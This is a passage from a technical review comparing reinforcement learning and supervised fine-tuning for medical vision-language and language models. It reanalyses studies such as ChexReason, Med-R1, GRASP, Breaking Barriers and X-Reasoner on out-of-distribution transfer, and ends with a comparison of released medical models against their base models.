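Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) report the first of these results in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*. They built ChexReason from MedGemma-4B. The model takes a frontal chest X-ray, writes out its reasoning, and selects all that apply from 14 labels such as pneumonia, fracture and "no finding".

The training images came from MIMIC-CXR, where a program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. For SFT, Berger and colleagues used 2,000 images with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5. They gave Gemini the correct labels and told it to write as if it were working them out. Radiologists reviewed 100 examples, and the researchers revised the instructions based on their feedback. They then ran GRPO on 1,000 other images, with four attempts at each. The simpler of their two reward functions divides the number of labels that are in both the model's list and the reference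 list by the number that are in either. If the reference lists an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, and the model lists an enlarged heart and pneumonia, the reward is 1/3.

The model was tested on 518 images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection with the same 14 labels as the training data, and on 488 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which uses a different labelling scheme. Only nine NIH categories matched the training labels. Neither institution supplied training images, so both tests are out-of-distribution, but CheXpert is closer to the training data.

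Macro-F1 rose from 0.282 to 0.346 on CheXpert between the SFT checkpoint and the final model, but fell from 0.299 to 0.243 on NIH. Berger and colleagues conclude that GRPO fitted the model to the labelling convention that MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert share, rather than to features of disease that are the same everywhere. They think the model had learned more general principles from Gemini's reasoning, and that GRPO partly undid this. They suggest that careful SFT may be the better choice for developers with few resources.

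### The same nine labels on both tests

The two macro-F1 scores are averages over different sets of labels, 14 for CheXpert and nine for NIH. The middle column below is this reference's own average of the paper's CheXpert scores over only the nine labels that both tests use.

| Model | CheXpert, 14 labels | CheXpert, nine shared labels | NIH, nine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, untrained | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
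| MedGemma-4B after SFT | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| ChexReason (SFT, then GRPO) | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.062 |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.297 |

The gain from GRPO on CheXpert falls from 0.064 to 0.010 when only the labels shared with the NIH test are counted. About 65% of the published gain comes from lung opacity, a label the NIH test leaves out. MedGemma scored 0.748 on this label before training, 0.161 after SFT, and 0.743 after GRPO. Much of the apparent fitting to CheXpert is therefore GRPO recovering performance lost during SFT.

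ChexReason's drop from CheXpert to NIH also shrinks, from 30% to 11%, which is less than the untrained model's 20%. Its loss on NIH relative to the SFT checkpoint is unchanged, because both of those scores already used nine labels. But ChexReason and untrained MedGemma have the same NIH score, so GRPO only cancelled the benefit of SFT there. ChexReason does not beat the untrained model on CheXpert either.

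Berger and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the loss on NIH could be due to chance. If each of the nine labels had 50 true cases and 50 flagged images, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.5, the margin of error on the 0.056 loss would be about ±0.04 by the F1 formula given earlier. With 20 of each, it would be about ±0.06, and the interval would include zero. Some labels in the CheXpert test seem to be very rare, because several of the published F1 scores are simple fractions such as 0.667, 0.750 and 0.875.

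### Did the labelling convention cause the loss?

If GRPO had fitted the model to MIMIC-CXR's labels, the improvement should be clearest on other images from MIMIC-CXR. Berger and colleagues had set aside 500 of these for validation. (They label the set "CheXpert validation" in their tables, but say in the text that the images came from MIMIC-CXR.) Macro-F1 on this set rose only from 0.253 to 0.258, even at the best checkpoint. Micro-F1, which pools all labels and so gives common findings more weight, fell from 0.415 to 0.391. Untrained MedGemma scored 0.270 in macro-F1 with the best of nine prompts. Because there was hardly any in-distribution gain, the experiment provides little evidence about whether such gains transfer.

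MIMIC-CXR and the CheXpert test probably also differ in how they were labelled. Berger and colleagues describe CheXpert's labels as the output of an automatic program. But in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) state that expert radiologists labelled by hand the CheXpert test set they used, which also had 518 images. If the two sets are the same, as seems likely, the test has the same label names as the training data but not the quirks of the labelling program.

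The images are another possible cause. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) points out that chest X-ray models can exploit shortcuts tied to how a hospital takes its images or which patients it sees. The NIH test changes both the hospital and the labelling, so radiologists could separate their effects by relabelling the NIH images using CheXpert's definitions. The likely cause would be the labelling if the loss from GRPO then disappeared, or the images if it persisted.

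Berger and colleagues also argue that the problem lies in reinforcement learning itself, because NVIDIA's NV-Reason-CXR-3B, which had far more training, does much worse on NIH than on CheXpert. Myronenko and colleagues trained this model from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model. They recorded radiologists thinking aloud over 100 cases and had a language model rewrite 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports in the same style for SFT. They then ran GRPO on all 227,000 MIMIC-CXR cases. In their own evaluation on CheXpert, macro-F1 rose from 0.497 after SFT to 0.600 after GRPO. On the nine shared labels it rose more, from 0.394 to 0.536, so the gain does not depend on the labels that NIH lacks, as ChexReason's does. Some of the gain may come from the additional images, since GRPO used more than twice as many as SFT.

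No one has published an NIH score for NV-Reason's SFT checkpoint, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning caused the low NIH score. The drop is also a poor measure of transfer, for the reasons given earlier. NV-Reason scored 0.531 higher than untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the nine CheXpert labels and 0.235 higher on NIH, so a little under half of the gain carried over. Part of both gains probably comes from output format. Myronenko and colleagues found that the untrained model did not follow their format. When they asked it about each finding separately, it scored 0.330 on CheXpert, compared with 0.228 in Berger and colleagues' evaluation.

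The two papers also report different CheXpert scores for NV-Reason after training (0.755 and 0.600), and the reason is unclear. With the lower score, the model's drop from CheXpert to NIH on the shared labels would be about 45% instead of 57%.

### Training on one type of scan

Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning transfers well comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2-VL-2B, a general model with 2 billion parameters. Their questions cover eight types of image, including CT, MRI, ultrasound, skin photographs and microscope slides. They trained a separate model on each type and tested every model on all eight.

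The average accuracy in the paper is 69.9%, which includes tests on the type of image each model was trained on. Without those tests, the average is 66.1%. The models averaged 96.7% on the type they were trained on, and the untrained model averaged 38.1%. Training therefore raised accuracy by 58.6 points on the trained type and 28.0 points on other types, so here too just under half of the gain carried over.

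SFT models averaged 54.1%, counting the type they were trained on, which is 15.8 points below GRPO. Lai and colleagues do not report SFT scores on unfamiliar types separately. If SFT also reached 96.7% on the trained type, its average on the others would be about 48%, still better than no training.

They also used GRPO to train models that give only the letter of the answer. These scored 68.8% on unfamiliar types, slightly more than the models that reason in writing. Their advantage over SFT, unlike Med-RLVR's, probably doesn't come from written reasoning, since neither they nor the SFT models write any. This assumes that the SFT models were also trained on answers alone, as the paper implies.

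The model may not be transferring medical knowledge, though. In a second set of experiments, Lai and colleagues trained on one kind of question and tested on the others. The untrained model identified the type of scan correctly 59.9% of the time. After GRPO on any one of the other four kinds of question, such as anatomy or lesion grading, it was right 97% to 99% of the time. Training on lesion grading is unlikely to teach a model the difference between CT and MRI, so the model could probably already tell them apart, and training got it to give the answer reliably.

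Two other papers report similar advantages for reinforcement learning over SFT. *MedVLM-R1* (2025) used only 600 questions about MRI scans for training, and found GRPO ahead of SFT by 16% on CT and 35% on X-rays. The questions in its published examples are about which organ or tissue an image shows, which is easier than finding disease. *Med-Scout* (2026) used training tasks about the geometry of medical images. With HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, SFT scored 74.6% on the paper's own test and reinforcement learning scored 73.8%. On six outside benchmarks, SFT improved scores little or not at all and sometimes lowered them, while reinforcement learning consistently raised them.

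### Finding unfamiliar structures

*MedReasoner* (Yan, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested a different skill, locating what a vague question refers to. A user might ask about "the irregular shadow", and the model has to draw a box around the right structure and mark two points inside it. A separate model, which the researchers left unchanged, turns these into an exact outline. The main score for the box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct boxes share as a percentage of the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 100.

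To test transfer, researchers trained Lingshu-7B, a medical vision-language model, on 6,000 images from the five most frequent categories and tested it on nine other categories. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning refused 91% of the questions and had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.32%. With a reasoning prompt, it refused none, but its IoU was only 6.32%. The best model trained with reinforcement learning reached 17.67%.

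SFT hardly worked even on familiar categories. When the training data covered all categories, SFT raised IoU only from 8.19 to 9.15, while reinforcement learning raised it to 32.42. The refusals are a striking failure, but SFT had almost no gain that could have failed to transfer. Reinforcement learning also has an advantage on this task because its reward includes IoU itself and gives partial credit for a box that is nearly right. SFT learns to reproduce the coordinates as text, and almost identical text can describe a very different box.

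### Short answers and yes/no questions

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *GRASP*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with each method on the same 12,893 questions, for the same number of passes. The answers were one to three words long, and the SFT model was trained on the answers alone. For reinforcement learning they used GSPO, a method related to GRPO that adjusts each attempt as a whole rather than token by token. The out-of-distribution test had 11,575 questions from another source, covering eight types of image.

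SFT fitted the training sources better than GSPO did. On SLAKE, one of those sources, SFT raised accuracy from 43.4% to 71.3%, while GSPO raised it to 59.8%. On open-ended questions from the new source, the two methods nearly tied at 22.9% and 22.8%, up from 15.9% without training. On yes/no questions, SFT reduced balanced accuracy from 63.6% to 47.1%, and GSPO reduced it to 60.8%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the group of questions whose correct answer is "yes" and the group whose correct answer is "no", so chance level is 50%. A researcher who tested only open-ended questions would therefore judge the two methods about equal and miss the harm SFT did on yes/no questions.

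Dong and colleagues also trained a model with SFT and reinforcement learning in sequence, as Berger and colleagues did. This model scored 27.0% across all the out-of-distribution questions, compared with 21.2% for SFT alone and 25.6% for the untrained model. Adding reinforcement learning to SFT improved transfer here instead of reducing it. The comparison is slightly uneven because the combined model had one pass of each method, while the SFT model had two passes of SFT.

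One baseline, which the text experiments lacked, was SFT on the model's own correct attempts. It scored 26.4% on the new source, against 28.0% for GSPO, and only 45.4% on SLAKE. This training therefore helped the model much less than reinforcement learning did. But the attempts came from the untrained model, which failed nearly three quarters of the open-ended training questions in all 16 tries. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new attempts as the model improves, so it can learn from questions that were too hard at first.

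### When reinforcement learning helps

In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) varied both the starting model and the size of the shift. They ran reinforcement learning on three image classification tasks, starting from either the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B or OctoMed, a version of it with extensive medical supervised fine-tuning. They measured accuracy on a single answer and Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. A model with high Pass@16 and low accuracy can produce the right answer but does not do so reliably.

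Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the training task and often on closely related tasks, such as the same organs seen in another plane. The gains were smaller when models trained on abdominal organs were tested on pneumonia in chest X-rays. Accuracy barely changed when the test used a different kind of image, such as tissue slides after training on organ scans. Pass@16 sometimes fell, especially when training started from the general model. Jeddi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to choose answers it could already produce, while SFT widens the range of questions it can answer. They recommend measuring Pass@K first and using SFT where it is low.

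However, random guessing can produce a high Pass@16 on multiple-choice questions. The organ task has 11 options, so a model that guessed at random would pick the right one at least once in 16 attempts 78% of the time. A high Pass@16 may therefore mean only that the model's answers vary. The evidence that SFT widens a model's range is also less controlled than the rest, because it comes from comparing OctoMed with Qwen, and OctoMed's SFT was much larger than any of the reinforcement learning runs.

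As they had recommended, they then trained OctoMed further with reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions from PMC-VQA, a collection of questions about images. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on PMC-VQA and by an average of 2.5 points on five other benchmarks. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each test had about 200 questions, too few to distinguish any individual gain from chance.

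### What might reconcile the results

The table compares the out-of-distribution scores, with ChexReason's macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Experiment | What changes | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChexReason, NIH | Hospital and labelling | 24.3 | 29.9 | 24.3 (after SFT) |
| Med-R1 | Type of image | 38.1 | 54.1 (includes trained type) | 69.9 (includes trained type) |
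| MedReasoner | Anatomical or disease category | – | 6.3 | 17.7 |
| GRASP, open-ended | Question source | 15.9 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| GRASP, yes/no | Question source | 63.6 | 47.1 | 60.8 |

The type of shift probably explains part of the disagreement. In Med-R1, questions about every type of image come from the same collection and have the same format, so a model that has learned to answer such questions properly keeps that advantage. On the NIH images, the standard for a correct answer may have changed. The size of the shift is harder to judge. Jeddi and colleagues found almost no transfer between kinds of image, whereas Lai and colleagues found a gain of 28 points. Each of Jeddi and colleagues' tasks has its own fixed set of classes, so practice at naming organs helps little with naming tissues. Med-R1's training questions are more varied.

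The SFT baselines also differ in their training data. Berger and colleagues used reasoning written by a much stronger model, and theirs is the only row in which SFT clearly beats reinforcement learning. The SFT models in GRASP, and apparently in Med-R1, learned from short answers. In the text experiments, too, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was much more competitive than SFT on answers. Reinforcement learning may therefore transfer better than SFT on bare answers, but not better than SFT on good reasoning.

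Gains also depend on the starting model. ChexReason started from MedGemma, which already had medical training and followed the output format, so it had less to gain than Med-R1, whose base model scored 38.1%. The best form of SFT depended on the model too. Berger and colleagues found that SFT with a fixed 12-step reading of the X-ray was the best of four formats for Qwen2.5-VL-3B (macro-F1 0.208) but the worst for MedGemma (0.139).

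More varied training data might prevent a loss like ChexReason's. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write chest X-ray reports, using SFT and then GRPO on data from many institutions. It outperformed earlier models on two data sources held out of training. On those sources, they compared it with other developers' models but not with its own SFT checkpoint, so the gain could have come from the data, SFT or GRPO.

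None of these experiments varies the distribution shift, the SFT data and the starting model separately. An easy first step would be to repeat ChexReason's GRPO stage starting from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which Berger and colleagues had already fine-tuned on the same images, and test both checkpoints on NIH data.

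## Reasoning training outside medicine, tested on medical questions

Mathematics and programming offer far more questions with answers that a program can check than medicine does, so developers would save a lot of work if training on those subjects also improved medical answers. Two well-known studies disagree on whether it does. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) concludes that gains from reinforcement learning are mostly limited to subjects that resemble the training data. *X-REASONER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained only on general text improved on medical questions and even on medical images.

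### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues started with 466 models on Hugging Face and kept 12 that had gone through reinforcement learning on publicly documented data. They added a small coding model, Absolute Zero Reasoner, and larger versions of several models, for a total of 18. Most were trained on mathematics, code or both, a few on finance, chat or following instructions, and none on medicine. Hu and colleagues compared each model with its base model on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five they call knowledge-intensive, which cover medicine (MedQA and PubMedQA), law, finance and checking facts against tables. They count a test as in-domain if it is in the same broad area as the training data. This is looser than "in-distribution", because the questions can come from a different source.

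The main measure is a pooled gain, which weights each benchmark by N × R, its number of problems times its number of runs. AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, was run 16 times, so it has a weight of 480 and counts nearly as much as the 500 problems in MATH-500.

They also report odds ratios. The odds of a right answer are the accuracy divided by the error rate, so an accuracy of 60% means odds of 1.5. On one benchmark, the odds ratio is the trained model's odds divided by the base model's. Going from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.5, and going from 90% to 95% gives 2.1. To pool several benchmarks, Hu and colleagues use

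odds ratio = sum of (N × R × A_f × (1 − A_b)) ÷ sum of (N × R × A_b × (1 − A_f))

where A_f and A_b are the accuracies of the trained model and its base. A ratio above 1 means that training helped.

The first row of the table gives the published averages. The other two are this reference's own calculations from the results for each model.

| Gain over the base model, 18 models | In domain | Out of domain | Difference |
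|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +2.87 | −3.19 | 6.07 |
| Median | +1.7 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean without the two larger Absolute Zero models | −0.2 | −3.7 | 3.4 |

The means depend heavily on a few models. Without the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner, which gained 30.1 and 25.0 points in domain, the average in-domain gain disappears. Eight of the 18 models lost accuracy even in domain, so it is hard to conclude that gains fail to carry over when these models had none.

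The same two models raise the average in-domain odds ratio from 1.11 to 3.10. The average out-of-domain ratio is 1.32, which would normally mean improvement, but the average gain is negative. Averages of ratios are biased upwards. For example, if one model's odds double and another's halve, the average ratio is 1.25.

If we treat the 18 models as a sample of all such models, the 95% interval for the mean difference of 6.07 points runs from about −2.4 to 14.5. Even this interval is too narrow, because five of the models share the same base and so are not independent.

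### Answers that the scoring probably missed

The two large gains probably have little to do with reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, before reinforcement learning and 76.8% afterwards. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 67.3% before reinforcement learning, so the larger model must already have been able to program, and the scoring program presumably failed to extract valid answers from its output. The paper also gives two different figures for the larger model's out-of-domain loss, 23.3 and 38.8 points.

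The medical scores have similar problems. Hu and colleagues report in the main text that the finance model Fino1-8B scored 1.28% on PubMedQA, down from 3.26% for its base model. Their appendix lists 12.8% and 32.6%, so the main text probably has the decimal point in the wrong place. A base score of 32.6% is about the level of guessing among yes, no and maybe, while 3.26% would be far below it.

That is still suspiciously low. The base model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and AlphaMed's developers measured 75.2% for it on PubMedQA and 58.7% on MedQA, while Hu and colleagues report only 26.6% on MedQA. Part of the MedQA gap may be due to different questions, since Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on metacognition as their source and may have used a modified version. Other base scores are far below what guessing would give. The base of the 14-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model got 7.6% on PubMedQA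 and 5.2% on MedQA, and after training on code the model got 63.2% and 40.1%. The training on code is very unlikely to have taught it that much medicine.

Medians are less sensitive to such cases. On MedQA, ten of the 18 models improved and eight got worse, with a median change of about half a point. On PubMedQA, eight improved, nine got worse and one stayed the same, with a median change of −0.1 points. The typical model's scores on medical questions therefore barely changed, which supports Hu and colleagues' conclusion better than their averages do.

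The results are most informative when the base model could clearly answer the questions. DeepCoder-14B-Preview, trained on code, went from 78.1% to 79.1% on MedQA, a change well within chance. Fin-o1-14B, trained on finance, fell from 82.5% to 68.3%. Its AIME score also fell, from 67.5% to 22.1%, so the decline was not specific to medicine.

### One small model, three subjects

To isolate the effect of the training subject, Hu and colleagues ran GRPO three times on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small distilled R1 model. They used mathematics questions in one run, code questions in another and questions from knowledge-intensive subjects in the third. Each run made one pass through 40,000 questions with the same settings.

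The model trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points outside it, although it improved on six of the seven programming benchmarks. Training on code helped less consistently with mathematics, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, fell from 74.7% to 70.0%. Neither the mathematics model nor the code model improved overall on the knowledge-intensive tests. The model trained on knowledge-intensive questions got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge-intensive questions.

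The released models show the same contrast between subjects. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on knowledge-intensive tests. The mathematics and programming averages again include the Absolute Zero models.

Pooling also hides variation between benchmarks in the controlled experiment. The mathematics model scored higher than its base on eight of the 12 out-of-domain benchmarks. Its largest drop, from 52.0% to 44.7% on the financial test FinBench, probably accounts for most of the pooled loss. The results on the two medical tests were as follows.

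| Model | MedQA (%) | PubMedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before training | 26.1 | 61.6 |
| After mathematics | 23.3 | 63.6 |
| After code | 22.2 | 66.2 |
| After knowledge-intensive questions | 22.1 | 63.6 |
| After a mix of all three | 28.5 | 66.6 |
| After mathematics, first pass of a longer run | 30.8 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before training | 20.1 | 46.7 |
| After mathematics | 53.5 | 51.8 |

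On MedQA, the small Qwen model scores about as well as guessing among four options, both before and after training. If it lacks the medical facts, better reasoning can't help it much, so the experiment was unlikely to find transfer to MedQA even if larger models benefit.

By contrast, training on mathematics alone raised Llama's MedQA score by 33 points. The model can't have learned that much medicine from mathematics problems, so it must have already known many of the answers and started giving them in a form the scoring program could read. Hu and colleagues report only the pooled out-of-domain gain for this model, 1.4 points, and present it as further evidence that transfer is weak.

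They also found that the gap widens as training continues. In a two-pass run on mathematics, the in-domain gain rose from 1.7 points after 100 steps to 4.7 after 1,200, while the out-of-domain loss grew from 0.3 to 1.5. About 70% of the widening therefore came from the model getting better at mathematics, and the rest from it getting worse elsewhere. Contrary to the pooled trend, the model scored above its base on both MedQA and PubMedQA at all four checkpoints with separate scores.

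However, those medical scores may not be comparable with the base model's. After one pass of mathematics, the original model scored 23.3% on MedQA and 87.1% on MATH-500, while the one from the longer run scored 30.8% and 72.6%. All six Qwen models from the follow-up experiments, including the one trained on a mix, score higher on MedQA and lower on MATH-500 than the original three. Something in the evaluation most likely changed between the two batches. If so, the mixed model's apparent advantage on MedQA is not evidence that mixing subjects helps.

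### X-Reasoner

X-Reasoner comes from a Microsoft team that includes everyone who wrote Med-RLVR. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes both images and text. Liu and colleagues first applied SFT for four passes over 114,000 mathematics, code and science questions, each with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They then applied GRPO to 57,000 mathematics questions. Neither stage used images. The baseline is the original model, prompted to reason step by step. It already follows the answer format well, so format should matter less here than in *Breaking Barriers*.

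The table shows two of the medical tests. The NEJM Image Challenge consists of picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro Health (%) | NEJM Image Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 41.8 |
| SFT on general text | 50.4 | 45.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 50.3 | 44.4 |
| Both (X-Reasoner) | 53.1 | 45.7 |
| Both, using MedQA questions instead | 55.8 | – |

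X-Reasoner gained 5.3 points on MMLU-Pro Health and 3.9 points on the NEJM quizzes. The rule of thumb from the section on confidence intervals gives these gains 95% intervals of about 1.9 to 8.7 and 0.7 to 7.1 respectively, so both are probably real. SFT on general text also raised MedQA accuracy from 50.5% to 55.2%. But reinforcement learning on mathematics alone added only 2.5 points on MMLU-Pro Health, or 2.9 in another of the paper's tables, and either gain could be due to chance.

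The same two stages still worked better with medical questions than with general text. Using MedQA's training questions, they gained 8.0 points on MMLU-Pro Health, and general text achieved about two thirds of that. Liu and colleagues call mathematics an "anchor domain" because training on it helped in medicine, whereas training on MedQA did not consistently help in mathematics. They base this on a comparison that uses only reinforcement learning and two tests per subject, and most of the differences are small.

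Two ablations help to interpret the gains. After SFT on MedQA reasoning, about 17% of the model's answers never ended because it kept rechecking itself. Forcing it to stop and answer raised its score on MMLU-Pro Health from 49.0% to 54.2%. Without that step, SFT would have shown almost no benefit on this test. The other ablation removed image questions that a model could answer without the image. X-Reasoner still led its base model by 2 to 3 points on five general image benchmarks, so its improvement there did not come only from better guessing based on the text. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this check on the medical images.

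The paper also helps to settle whether Med-RLVR's advantage over SFT came from reinforcement learning or from written reasoning. With MedQA training questions and the new base model, reinforcement learning scored 53.6% on MMLU-Pro Health, compared with 47.2% for SFT on answers alone and 54.2% for SFT on written reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore had no advantage over SFT when the SFT examples included reasoning.

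### Other evidence on transfer from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems and tested it on benchmarks including HeadQA, a collection of Spanish healthcare exams. Reinforcement learning raised its HeadQA score from 37.6% to 40.2%, while two versions of supervised fine-tuning lowered it to about 35%. If they used HeadQA's standard test set of 2,742 questions, the margin of error on each change would be roughly ±1.8 points, so the gain and the losses are probably real, though small. All these scores are low for a model of this size, and the scoring method may have understated its medical knowledge.

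Training length may explain why SFT on reasoning hurt here but helped X-Reasoner. Huan and colleagues made only one and a half passes through their data, while X-Reasoner's training made four. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also reports weak transfer after training the same base model on mathematics for one pass, but argues that such results may reflect too little training rather than a limit of SFT. However, X-Reasoner's base model and data were different too.

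Hou, Zhang and colleagues pointed out another imbalance in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026). Reinforcement learning usually trains on several attempts per question, while SFT gets one worked solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 general tasks. SFT with one solution per question transferred less well than reinforcement learning. With about 138,000 solutions and attempts, as many as reinforcement learning had used, SFT transferred about equally well, and with a suitable mix of sources it transferred better.

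Their results also show how much a general gain can depend on whether the scorer can read the model's answers. Reinforcement learning raised the average over the 12 tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. On MMLU-Pro, which includes health questions, the score rose from 9.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, to 45.7%. This task and two others with low starting scores account for about eight of the ten points gained in the average.

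*MedPRMBench* (2026) measures transfer in process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of answering questions. Graders trained on mathematics missed most clinical errors. Transfer from medicine to mathematics was much better. After training on medical reasoning, a grader's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematics, rose from 10.8 to 55.3, which placed it fourth of ten. This difference is unsurprising because a grader can check much of a calculation from what is on the page, but may not detect a false statement about a drug if it hasn't learned the relevant facts. The result may not apply to models that answer medical questions and have already learned those facts.

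### Model size, data or starting point?

Model size is the obvious difference between the two main studies, but it can't fully explain their different results. Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and X-Reasoner has 7 billion. DeepCoder, with 14 billion parameters and a strong base score, showed almost no medical gain.

The models' starting points matter more. More than half of the base models in *Breaking Barriers*, including DeepCoder's, could already reason in writing, whereas X-Reasoner's total gain includes learning to write long chains of reasoning. The closest match to Hu and colleagues' mathematics experiment is X-Reasoner's second stage, which added 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro Health, with a margin of about ±3.4. For that stage, the two studies largely agree that reinforcement learning on mathematics has little or no effect on medical questions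 when the model can already reason.

A starting model's earlier training can also make transfer look worse than it is. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* gave the same medical SFT to two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and one already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 62.6% on MedQA, and the R1-trained model scored 35.7%. The paper concludes that R1's general reasoning does not transfer well to medicine, and calls the comparison fair because both models share a backbone. But according to Huan and colleagues, the R1-trained model was built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, so it may have been weak in medicine before it was trained on R1's reasoning.

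The mix of training data could matter too. X-Reasoner's SFT questions included science, and some of them may have touched on biology, so its gain is not purely a transfer from mathematics. No one has yet trained the same model on R1's reasoning with and without the science questions and compared the medical scores.

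## Released medical models compared with their base models

In the training experiments, researchers built models to answer a research question. Researchers can also study models already in use, by comparing the scores of a published medical model and the general model it was built from on the same tests. Hu and colleagues made this kind of comparison with models trained on mathematics and code.

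Comparing released medical models with their base models shows the results of full-scale training, and researchers can easily test many models on many tasks because they don't have to train any. But developers usually change several things at once, such as the medical text, the style of the answers, the training method and how much the model writes before answering, and many don't disclose their training data.

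### Ten medical models and their bases

The best-known study of this kind found little benefit from medical training. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with their base models on exam-style questions. The extended version by Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, covers ten models and adds questions about clinical notes. The ten models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and derive from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Five were trained on research articles from PubMed, some also on clinical guidelines, conversations or exam questions. The three Med42 models were trained on other sources, including exam questions and flashcards, and the data for the two OpenBioLLM models is undisclosed. None of the ten is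 a reasoning model in the sense of the earlier sections, so the study mainly concerns domain-adaptive pretraining and SFT.

The tests consist of 13 sets of knowledge questions (MedMCQA, PubMedQA, two versions of MedQA and nine MMLU subjects) and eight sets based on clinical notes.

1. Draw ten prompt formats that differ only in layout, and add a hand-written default format. Draw ten sets of three worked examples. This gives 110 combinations.
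2. Try them on up to 500 validation questions and keep the combination with which this particular model does best.
3. Run the medical model and its base on the test questions, each with its own best prompt.
4. Compute a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference in accuracy. The medical model wins if the whole interval is above zero and loses if it is all below. Otherwise the two models tie.

| Tests | Comparisons | Won (%) | Tied (%) | Lost (%) |
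|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions, no examples | 89 | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Knowledge questions, three examples | 89 | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 75 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 30 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |

If medical training made no difference, the medical models would win about 2.5% of comparisons and lose about 2.5% by chance, but they lost far more than 2.5%. On the knowledge questions, BioMistral-7B was the only medical model that won more often than it lost both with and without examples, and its absolute scores were low.

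The clinical notes are the harder test of transfer, because none of the training sources that Jeong and colleagues list is a collection of hospital notes. However, the 56.7% is 17 of 30 comparisons, from ten models on three tests. In two tests, the model has to work out what an abbreviation in a short extract stands for. In the third, MedNLI, it has to judge whether one statement follows from another. This row of the table doesn't cover longer notes, because they filled the models' input limit and left no room for worked examples.

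Medical training helped most on the tests with longer notes. Four of these tests give the full note and ask whether the patient has asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity. Without examples in the prompt, Med42-v1-70B and Clinical-Camel-70B beat their base model, Llama-2-70B, by around 20 points or more on these four tests. Across all eight note-based tests, they won 75% and 87.5% of comparisons respectively and lost none. Jeong and colleagues warn that this may overstate the benefit of medical training. Llama-2-70B had no training in following instructions, while both medical models had conversations in their training data. Their gains may therefore come more from learning to answer questions than from learning about patients. When the prompt included examples, Clinical-Camel-70B won no comparisons, but this setting included only the three tests with short extracts, so it is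 unclear whether the examples or the change of tests removed its advantage.

### Losses caused by the form of the answer

Jeong and colleagues marked an answer as right only if it matched the key exactly, apart from details such as capitals and spaces. They also tried restricting the model's output to one of the option letters. With this restriction, on knowledge questions with no examples in the prompt, the medical models' losses to their base models fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and their wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%.

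More than half of the losses therefore disappeared when the models were restricted to the option letters. The most extreme case was BioMedGPT-LM-7B, which often refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant on the clinical notes and lost all eight comparisons. It won half of them when restricted to the option letters. Medical training seems to have damaged some models' ability to answer in the requested form more than their medical knowledge.

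The medical models compare better with their base models when answers are restricted, but they still show no consistent advantage. On knowledge questions without examples in the prompt, they won only slightly more often than they lost, and most comparisons were ties. On clinical notes with three examples, they won 33.3% of comparisons and lost 43.3%.

### How a shared prompt inflates the benefit

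Developers had reported much better results for the same models. According to Jeong and colleagues, six of the nine publications that introduced the models compared them with their base models, but none tested the differences for statistical significance or fully accounted for the effect of the prompt.

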